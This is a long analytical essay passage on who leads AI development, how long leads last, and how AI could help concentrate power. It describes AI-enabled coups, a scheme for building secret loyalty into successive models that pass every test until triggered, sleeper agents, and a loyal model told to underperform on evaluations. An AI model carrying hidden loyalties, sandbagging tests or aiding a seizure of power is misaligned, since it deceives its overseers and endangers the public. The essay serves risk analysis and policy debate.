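OpenAI's early critics made a different mistake by assuming that it would keep publishing its research. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk a blog post by Scott Alexander, which argued that OpenAI's plan to publish was dangerous. Sutskever explained the worry to his colleagues. If AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He added that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and Musk agreed. Sutskever's remark accurately forecast that OpenAI would become less open.

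Alexander returned to the subject ten years later in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). In a footnote, he explains that he and others objected to the original plan because they did not yet know about compute, training or scaling. They assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a leaked algorithm could become a frontier developer. In fact, he writes, people can use an open-weight model but cannot improve on it. That goes a little too far, since Cursor built a better programming model on top of Kimi K2.5. But Cursor has money and chips, which most people who download a model lack.

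The correction suggests that leaks are less of a risk and concentrated power is more of one. If the new owner of a leaked model still lacks the compute to become a rival developer, a leak spreads less power than the critics feared. The same need for compute keeps the number of frontier developers small, and OpenAI's founders had that worry about Google.

### Two opposite forecasts from 2023

In the months after ChatGPT's success, one insider predicted that no company could keep a lead, and another predicted that hardly anyone could challenge his own company. The first was Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, who circulated a memo inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The memo leaked the next month, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, saying that they disagreed with it. A moat, in the investor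 Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

Sernau's argument began with Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights had leaked in March. Within weeks hobbyists had it running on a laptop and even on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. They were also improving it with a technique called LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, while LoRA trains a much smaller set of numbers that describes the changes, which cut the cost of an update to around $100. People can also combine these updates and so build on each other's work. Sernau reasoned that thousands of hobbyists working on small models would improve them faster than a company that had to retrain a giant model from scratch. He expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He predicted that open models would eventually overtake OpenAI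 unless it changed its stance, and that Meta would be the one clear winner because everyone was working on its design for free.

He was right that secrets would not last and that the gap would be short. In each of the three eras SemiAnalysis describes, a leading laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. Meta also did well for a while, and its Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest open model when it came out in July 2024.

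Open models have never held a clear lead over closed ones, as the investor Tomasz Tunguz observed in July 2026 from three years of users' votes between pairs of models. Customers paid closed developers tens of billions of dollars. The open models that came closest to the lead were also not small ones patched by hobbyists. One company trained Kimi K3, which is more than two hundred times the size of the 13-billion-parameter models that had impressed Sernau.

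Some of Sernau's error came from the evidence he had. The developers of Vicuna, a small model, had used GPT-4 to judge the model's answers against those of other chatbots, a method Sernau himself called suspect. In another test, human judges preferred the small model Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. A model can match another in a short conversation and still be much worse at hard programming, but the tests that would have shown this difference came later.

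Altman made the opposite forecast in India that June. Rajan Anandan, a venture investor who had once run Google's Indian business, asked him how an Indian team of a few engineers with about $10 million might build something substantial, Zee News reported. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, but that it was their job to try anyway. Windows Central restored the second part of that answer in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 seemed to have proved him wrong. Back in India the following month, Altman said that people had taken the remark out of context. He still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier, Storyboard18 reported, but said that small models and reasoning models had become "doable".

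Taken literally, the remark has held up, since no team with only $10 million in total has trained a model close to the best. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model beneath R1, at about $5.6 million, but the company had said that this covered only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments. Many people mistook it for the cost of the whole project. DeepSeek was also using a cluster of about 2,000 processors. Read more broadly, as a claim that nobody outside a few rich American companies could compete with OpenAI, the remark has proved wrong. Moonshot has competed with OpenAI with about 300 people, though with far more than $10 million.

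### Meta's two changes of mind

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared AI to operating systems, where free Linux had gradually displaced the closed versions of Unix that companies sold. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

Llama 4, the next generation, came out in April 2025 and did badly. The Decoder reported that its two models, Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13 points on the Artificial Analysis index, on which Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 a year later. DeepSeek had published V3 and R1 before Llama 4 came out. Zuckerberg's tone changed in July 2025, when Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* still promised to share the benefits of AI widely but said the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open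 source". Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's expensively rebuilt research group, was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot, and Meta's shares rose 6% that day. The Decoder thought Meta's enormous spending had to start paying for itself.

Four months later, Meta partly returned to open models. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models designed to run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued for American open models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he considered the biggest risk of AI to be a single entity with too much control, and promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark as well. That model, Muse Spark Open, was released on 15 October with 816 billion parameters. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight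 AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reported that Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Three days earlier, Meta had announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept both closed, so it now sells its best models and releases the weights of less capable ones.

Meanwhile Chinese developers had taken Meta's old place, and AFP named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as the open-weight frontrunners. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, says that the United States has lost its lead in both performance and adoption. Meta did not keep even the American lead for long, since Raschka considered Amazon's Ergo the strongest American open model by 1 December. Zuckerberg blames the restrictions on training data that American developers face, in remarks quoted by Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.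 He has an obvious interest in loosening those restrictions, and they can't explain why Llama 4 fell behind the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which work under the same laws.

His 2024 forecast therefore named the wrong company and was wrong that open models would reach first place, but he was right that they would stay competitive. This did not depend on Meta's continued generosity, because other developers kept supplying open models in 2025 for their own reasons.

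### The scenarios of 2024 and 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He observed that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best ideas and concluded that everybody else would fall behind. He expected "far more divergence" between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes the passage in full and objects that Aschenbrenner treated open models as a side issue. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner also warned that the laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that key breakthroughs would leak to China's government within 12 to 24 months.

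The forum post that scored Aschenbrenner's essays after two years grades his prediction of a durable American advantage "Wrong". It cites Chinese models that are only three to six months behind, are much cheaper, and have real advances in design. It also answers the objection that Chinese companies may have distilled American models. If they did, the post argues, his claim is even weaker, because an advantage that competitors can cheaply copy from a model's answers is not durable, however well the company guards its algorithms.

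That is mostly fair. In spring 2026 four American developers had models within a few points of one another, so the laboratories have not diverged either. But Aschenbrenner forecast that the gap would grow if the laboratories kept their secrets, and that China would keep up if the secrets leaked. China did keep up, but it is hard to know how much leaks contributed. DeepSeek and Moonshot published a good deal of original work, and distillation does not require a leak. Ihle and colleagues lend him some support. They found that the gap between open and closed models had widened since January 2025, though by much less than his phrase suggests. He was also right that the best models would stay closed.

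*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, does not predict which company will lead. It is a fictional account of the next few years, and its leading company, "OpenBrain", stands for whichever American developer gets ahead. The other developers are three to nine months behind. China's best company, "DeepCent", does impressive work with too few chips and is about six months behind in mid-2026.

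The story's guess about China was remarkably good. In July 2026 Moonshot was short of chips and, by Mowshowitz's estimate, about six months behind with Kimi K3. But Moonshot then released the model for anyone to download, a possibility that plays almost no part in the story. This omission is the main complaint in the essay on open models.

OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals in the scenario looks too long, at least for models the public can use. A gap of three to nine months would have shown up clearly in the benchmarks, but in 2026 the leading companies were overtaking one another every few weeks. However, the scenario is mostly about what OpenBrain does with its unreleased models, which public tests don't cover.

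### The scores

The table scores each forecast against the position in late 2026. A dash means that the forecaster made no clear prediction on that point.

| Forecast | Leading firm | Number near the front | Length of lead | Best models open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2015–18 | Google: miss | One: miss | Out of reach without billions: half right | Less open over time: hit |
| Lee, 2018 | Seven giants: mostly miss | A handful: hit | China catches up: nearly | – |
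| Webb, 2019 | Nine giants: mostly miss | A handful: hit | – | – |
| Sernau, April 2023 | Meta: right until late 2024 | Many: half right | Short: hit | Yes: miss |
| Altman, June 2023 | OpenAI: half right | No very small teams: hit | – | – |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | – | Fewer over time: miss so far | Growing: mostly miss | No: hit |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Meta: miss | – | – | Yes: miss |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Left blank | One ahead of several: miss for released models | China: hit. American rivals: too long | Barely considered |

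These forecasts are famous, and people tend to remember the ones that went badly wrong, so the hit rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The forecasters did worst at predicting which firms would lead. They did better at predicting how many would, where "a handful" would have been a good answer in any year since 2018. Those who expected the best models to stay closed have been right so far, and the two who expected open models to lead both thought Meta would win.

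### Leaders in older industries

Lasting leaders have been hard to name in other markets too. For *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used newspapers and magazines from the time to identify the first company to sell each of 50 kinds of consumer product. They found that 47% of these pioneers had failed and only 11% still led their markets. Earlier researchers had found that pioneers usually kept a large share, but they had relied on surveys of surviving companies, some of which wrongly remembered having been first. Golder and Tellis also found that about half of the companies that took the lead while their market was still growing fast were still in first place. These companies had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

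OpenAI fits the description of an early leader better than that of a pioneer. Other companies had sold access to chatbots and language models before ChatGPT, but none had nearly as many users. On this evidence, OpenAI has perhaps an even chance of remaining the largest seller, which is much better than a pioneer's chance.

Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra later studied how long leading brands keep first place, using records from 1921 to 2005. Half of the leaders in their sample lost it over periods of 12 to 39 years, whereas the lead in AI capability has been changing within months. Most of the brands in these studies sold things like food, soap and clothes, where a rival can't suddenly offer something twice as good, and their lead was in market share. The figures may help predict which chatbot people will pay for in 2040, but they are a poor guide to whose model will be the most capable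 next spring.

Predictions of permanent dominance have a bad reputation because of cases like MySpace. In February 2007 the Guardian ran a column by Victor Keegan headlined "Will MySpace ever lose its monopoly?" Keegan discussed the argument that the social network was becoming a natural monopoly because its users had put so much into their pages that they would not bother to move. By the following year, Facebook had more visitors worldwide.

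IBM's dominance lasted longer. The US government sued the company in January 1969 for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers, and dropped the case in 1982 as without merit. By then the industry had begun to move from large computers, where no competitor had beaten IBM, to small ones, where Microsoft and Intel soon controlled the most important parts. In 1992 IBM lost nearly $5 billion.

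Anthropic's rise looks more like the IBM story than the MySpace one. It grew by building a programming agent while its rivals competed on mathematics problems, not by winning over ChatGPT's users with a better chatbot. Most of the new money turned out to be in agents. Forecasters who extend today's ranking assume that the next big product will be the same kind as the last. That assumption is sometimes correct. A forecast in 2003 that Google would keep leading web search would have held for more than twenty years.

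### What a wrong guess refutes

Someone might have warned in 2023 that OpenAI would pull away from its rivals and become able to dictate to governments. Anthropic now has the top-scoring model. How much of the warning still holds depends on how much its argument relied on the company being OpenAI in particular.

OpenAI's founders started the organisation partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create what Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman called an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match or surpass people at most kinds of work. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a new company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator. Their fear applied to Musk as well as Hassabis, so Google's failure to pull far ahead doesn't refute it. To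 refute it, someone would have to show that no developer can get far enough ahead, or that boards, laws and rivals can restrain one that does.

A wrong forecast of who will lead in AI does more to weaken the case for a risk when both rest on the same reasoning. Sernau thought that closed developers couldn't really control how people used their models, because hobbyists would soon build equally good ones for a few hundred dollars. They did not, so that argument fails. People can still get around closed developers' rules by downloading a model that a large company has trained, but this is a different argument, which depends on large companies continuing to publish models. Musk picked Google because it had the money and the chips, and OpenAI caught up only after raising billions. His failed forecast should therefore strengthen the worry that AI will give power to whoever can spend the most.

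Misjudging the length of the lead is more serious than misjudging who holds it. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the leading company uses some of its months-long lead to slow down and make its systems safer. A company whose rivals are three weeks behind does not have months to use this way, whichever company it is. The scenario's account of how AI systems might come to deceive their makers does not depend on the lead, so these errors do not affect it.

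One company could still get far ahead, even though the lead has changed often since 2023. If AI begins to greatly speed up its own development, whichever company is leading then might stay in the lead, and the record so far suggests that few people would have named that company two years earlier.

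## Which ways of seizing power need a lead, and how long a lead?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He argued that this depends on whether its lead over the next project is longer than the takeoff, the time an AI system takes to go from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond anyone's. If so, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins, and it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The argument applies to any project with a long enough lead.

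Someone who only wants to take over a country may need a much shorter lead, or none at all.

### How long leads and takeoffs last

To estimate how long leads last, Bostrom collected the dates at which countries acquired six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
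| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

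The gap between the American and Soviet fusion bombs ends in 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage design like the American one. It had tested a less powerful kind in 1953.

Bostrom concluded that leads of a few months to a few years were typical. Leads used to last far longer; China, for example, kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years. In the twentieth-century races, spies and published information often helped followers catch up, as did knowing that the goal was achievable. The lags between AI developers in 2026 are at the short end of his range. The American leaders are a few weeks apart, and the best open-weight model is about four months behind.

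With leads of that length, a takeoff of days or weeks would probably leave one project alone in front. A takeoff of decades would leave several close together, and one that took months or a few years could go either way. Bostrom expressed its speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort spent improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first. Beyond a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant after that, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster still, and in one of Bostrom's illustrations ability rises a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover. If recalcitrance rises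 steeply, growth may slow. Bostrom did not claim to know which of these would happen.

Because a takeoff may speed up along the way, a project can win with a lead shorter than the whole takeoff. Bostrom imagined a twelve-month takeoff, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, in which the leader is six months ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival is six months in and three months short of the crossover. On these figures, any lead of more than three months would leave the rival in the slow phase before the crossover when the leader reached superintelligence.

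### Armies and officials that obey one person

Taking over one state requires much less than dominating the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, do it. All three depend on AI systems that outdo the best human experts at things like planning, hacking and designing weapons.

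In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how ordinary coups work. In Singh's account, the outcome depends on which side soldiers expect to win, because they rarely want to fight one another and most join the side they think will win. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects publicly, the announcement starts to look true. A tenth of the army can succeed this way, even against a majority that would have resisted had they known how many others agreed with them.

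The plotters still have to recruit that tenth, and in established democracies soldiers almost never cooperate. AI could remove the need for their cooperation. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that feels threatened by a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey his orders. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the hurry nobody settles which should prevail when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some of his illegal orders.

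A president could also seize power through the civil service, without robots, by replacing officials with AI systems that put presidential orders first. The president could then use these systems to watch opponents and to enforce neglected laws only against them. Democracies have been more vulnerable to this slower kind of coup than to military coups, and Davidson gave Venezuela as the clearest case.

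The leaders in these scenarios need control of an army or a civil service, and AI good enough to do its work. They don't need the best AI in the world, so the danger remains even if another developer overtakes the top one or catches up with it. Having more developers doesn't remove the danger either, because if five companies refuse to supply systems that obey one man, a sixth may agree, or the government may download an open-weight model and train it to obey. Forethought expects competition between militaries to rush the robots into service, so a narrow lead could even increase the danger.

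### Hidden loyalties

Someone outside the chain of command could get control of the same systems by deceit. Forethought's main example starts inside an AI company:

1. The chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions.
2. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor.
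4. The armed forces buy the later models, or weapons that those models designed.
5. The systems behave properly and pass every test until he gives the order.

Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The deception is still basic, and a company would struggle to put it into a major product without its engineers noticing. Once AI systems do the engineering, there may be no human engineers in a position to notice it.

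This plan depends on wide deployment, so the company's market share matters more than its lead. A lead still helps, because armies may all buy from the company with the best system, which would make it the only supplier. A company that is far ahead also has better AI tools than the inspectors looking for the hidden loyalty. But inspectors could fail even if the company had no lead, for instance because it won't show them its training data, or because hiding a loyalty turns out to be easier than finding one.

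Forethought recommends that armies buy from several independent developers, so that no single supplier could stage a coup. This might take many suppliers, because Davidson told Filan he thought secretly loyal systems making up 10% of a force could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. By that estimate, a company that supplied a fifth of the robots would have twice as many as it needed, even if its four competitors were just as advanced. The other suppliers' robots would protect the government only if they actively resisted. And if all five suppliers had used the same developer's AI to design their robots, that developer might control all the robots.

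### Abilities that only a few people have

Of the three methods, only exclusive access needs a gap in ability by definition. Suppose a few people control AI far better at hacking, designing weapons or political strategy than anything their opponents have. They might break into the army's autonomous weapons, disable some and command the rest. They might have AI design small drones and robots build them, producing a private army so quickly, and with so few human witnesses, that the government notices too late. A head of state might use AI advice to win elections, exploit loopholes in the constitution and outmanoeuvre the legislature.

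Such a plan could have an enormous workforce. Forethought calculates that by 2030 one AI project might run one billion to ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Because the copies never stop working, they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. This estimate assumes that such a system would need no more computation than a human brain, which may be far from true.

If the plotter runs an AI company and the target is a government, the gap that matters is between the company's AI and the government's. Three companies could be level with one another and all far ahead of the army. Forethought therefore says its argument makes no strong assumption about the number of leading projects, although it considers the risk significantly higher if there is only one. There can also be a gap within a company. Executives might demand an unrestricted version of the strongest model,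 for reasons such as productivity, while their employees get a limited version and the public gets neither.

Rivals at the same level make this kind of coup harder. They can sell the army a model good enough to find and repair the weaknesses the plotter hopes to use, and they can spot an attack that weaker models would miss. But they have to do so before the attempt, and a government that has bought nothing from them benefits little from their existence.

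The methods also reinforce one another. A secretly loyal system could do its best work for its master and deliberately work badly for everyone else, which would give the master a lead over people using the same model.

### Wealth

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds some economic routes to power that might not involve a coup, one of which needs no lead. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy workers produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI systems did most of the work and AI companies provided most of the tax revenue, governments would have more reason to please the companies than the voters. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on income from natural resources answer less to their citizens. This shift could happen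 with one AI company or fifty, although fifty would find it harder to agree on their demands.

Another route is for one company or country to become richer than the rest of the world combined. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Suppose one reached 1% and then doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%. It would produce half the world's output after about seven years, and 99% after about fourteen. If everyone else also doubled their output every year, its share would stay at 1%. A company would therefore have to keep its advantage for many years, during which governments could tax it, break it up or seize it.

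Influence over what people believe depends more on market share than on a technical lead. 80,000 Hours warns that people may come to rely on AI advisers whose advice subtly favours the companies that built them. If most voters and officials used one company's adviser, that company could have this influence even if a competitor had a more capable model.

### When four months become forty

A rival that is four months behind today could be much further behind if AI starts to speed up research. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster. The table shows the gap in ordinary months, meaning months of progress at the old pace.

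| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap if the rival never speeds up | Gap if the rival speeds up four months later | Gap if the rival speeds up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| 8 | 76 | 40 | 4 |
| 12 | 112 | 40 | 4 |

After four months, a rival working at the old speed reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate. By then the leader has made another 40 months of progress at the old speed, about the distance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. If the rival now speeds up too, the gap stops growing but does not close. Measured by release dates, the rival is still four months behind, but the difference between the two companies' best models is ten times what it was. If both developers speed up at the same moment, the gap stays at four months of progress at the old speed, which the rival can now cover in 12 days.

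Whether the leader pulls further ahead depends partly on what makes it faster. If it uses a model that anyone can rent, rivals can use the model too and will speed up at about the same time. If the leader keeps the model to itself, rivals have to build their own. Bostrom thought that a follower who fell too far behind might also lose the ability to copy the leader.

The tenfold figure is an assumption. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and AI that produces ten times as many ideas would not increase the number of chips to match. People who find the general argument plausible have also had trouble making it precise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, once argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a "soft takeoff", roughly an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that within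 a few months he had found an important flaw in one of the key arguments, and he offered an improved version.

### Is research already speeding up?

AI now does a large part of the work at the leading companies. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. In November it reported that its agents had completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

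These shares of the work don't translate directly into speed. If AI did 46% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only 1.85 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do more than 90% of the work, including the parts hardest to automate.

METR measured progress more directly in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), using OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text they have not seen. It calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This is the strongest public sign of acceleration. But a new idea from a human researcher could have caused it, and figures from one company can't show whether that company is improving faster than the others.

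In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI found much less ability to do AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. In its November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The acceleration worries OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to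 make safety rules mandatory (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

The evidence makes some acceleration of research very likely. It does not show that any company's research is ten times faster, and there is even less evidence that one company has sped up while its rivals have not. Both would have to be true for one company to gain a lead equal to forty months of research at the ordinary pace.

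### Models that never leave the company

In November 2026, Axios published Madison Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an investigation that drew on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, and researchers had found no reliable way to control them in internal tests. A mathematician at Anthropic had used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that others were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

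Keeping a dangerous model from the public reduces the risk of misuse, but it also creates the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe. A company can also use an internal model, which competitors cannot rent or distil, to help build the next one.

Anthropic has described one such model, "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used it heavily for programming and generating data, and in August 2026 had no plans to release it. Anthropic noticed an improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*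 (2026), suggested several possible reasons for holding it back, including that it was specialised for internal work or that releasing it would help others catch up.

A developer that withholds a model does not always have a long lead over its closest rival. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Neither developer was far ahead of the other, but both were further ahead of everyone else than outsiders could tell from their public models. Their lead over everyone else is the one that matters for a coup against a government.

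Outsiders can remain unaware of a discovery for years. Bostrom's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. Academics published its two main ideas in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers working for the British government had known them since the early 1970s, but the public did not learn this until much later. The cryptographers needed no new factories or test sites that could have revealed their work. An AI company needs large data centres, which are easy to see, but nobody can tell from a building how good the model inside it is.

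Outsiders may learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Forethought noted in its April 2025 report that companies did not have to reveal what their internal models could do, and that someone with a secretly loyal model could tell it to do badly on tests.

### Would close rivals prevent a takeover?

If other developers are only a few months behind, they might be able to stop anyone who tried to seize power. They could supply the threatened government with AI nearly as good as the plotter's, or use their own models to search for hidden loyalties. The government could also send in the police. How much it helps to have other developers close behind depends partly on how long the plotter's advantage has to last.

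A coup can be over in hours or days. Someone using AI to break into the army's weapons needs to be ahead only on the day of the attack, so a four-month lead would give them about 120 days to choose from. Afterwards, they could shut down or take over every rival developer in the country. However, the lead is useful only if the army already relies on weapons that AI can take over and its defenders have not yet fixed those weapons' weaknesses. A hacking lead that appears years before such weapons would be of little use for a coup.

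Plans that involve building things take longer. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay by the blogger pimpale, estimates that after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, a country would need two to five years to become able to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent fired them. That is one writer's guess, but the country would still have to manufacture and deploy any weapons the AI designed. A lead of four months is much too short for that unless AI also makes construction far faster.

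A small force can sometimes defeat a much larger one without building much. Members of Grace's reading group argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Critics replied that disease had killed many of the defenders and large numbers of local rebels had fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo thought this made the comparison stronger, because an AI system could also win by advising one human faction against another. If he is right, a plotter might need fewer factories and drones than the physical argument suggests. But relying on human allies would also bring back some of the limits on an ordinary coup, since they could refuse to help, quarrel or reveal the plot.

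A foreign government could end a lead overnight by stealing the leading model's weights, although it might have too few chips to run as many copies as the developer. Such a theft would reduce the chance that one country could dominate the others. It would do much less to prevent a coup at home, because a copy in Beijing does not protect the US Congress from an American company. Theft could also help someone plotting a coup, who might steal a version of the model that has no safeguards.

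#### How states might react

Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and powerful states to steal or destroy foreign ones. Anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner's chapter *the free world must prevail* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, has a strong incentive to do so. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, also thought that strong enough AI could probably undermine nuclear deterrence. A country that believes this and knows it is about to come second has a reason to act before its rival succeeds. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines a scenario in which the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and China considers military strikes on American data centres.

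Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this makes racing self-defeating. A country races because it thinks that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put their own survival first. If both beliefs are true, its rivals have a strong reason to stop it, so the race raises the risk of a war between great powers. They call this a trust dilemma, because each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

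A foreign rival that is close behind may therefore prevent world domination by threatening war. That threat does little to stop a president or a chief executive from seizing power at home, and fear of the rival can make such a seizure easier. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government merges all AI development into a single national project for security. The man in charge replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and those systems build a secret loyalty to him into the army's robots. Forethought thinks that centralising development could give the national project a lead of many years. Unlike a company, which would have to outpace its rivals to gain such a lead, a government could create one by closing down competing developers.

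## Can people lose control when no developer is ahead?

In other arguments, people lose control even though nobody is plotting a coup and no developer is ahead. Companies and governments hand more and more work to AI because their competitors do, and eventually people cannot take it back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such dangers systemic because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates sudden from gradual loss of control, and notes that when many systems interact, people may be unable to trace the harm to any one of them.

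### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People deliberately steer these systems when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thinking, so they have had to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems will depend less on people, and people will be less able to steer them.

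In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60% of national income for over a century. A worker can buy coffee because an employer needs her work. Once the employer can get the same work from AI, the money that paid her wages goes to whoever owns or supplies the AI, and businesses start producing for them instead. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures on employers to replace people with AI. Training an expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employing people also means paying payroll taxes and following minimum wage and safety rules. A company that has people check every decision is slower than one that doesn't. Once students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, which leaves fewer people who could do the job.

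Competitive pressure to replace people with AI doesn't require a leading developer. A bakery replaces its bookkeeper with an AI system because the bakery across the street did, regardless of which company trained the model. Fifty companies selling equally good bookkeeping systems would push the price down and probably speed up the replacement of bookkeepers.

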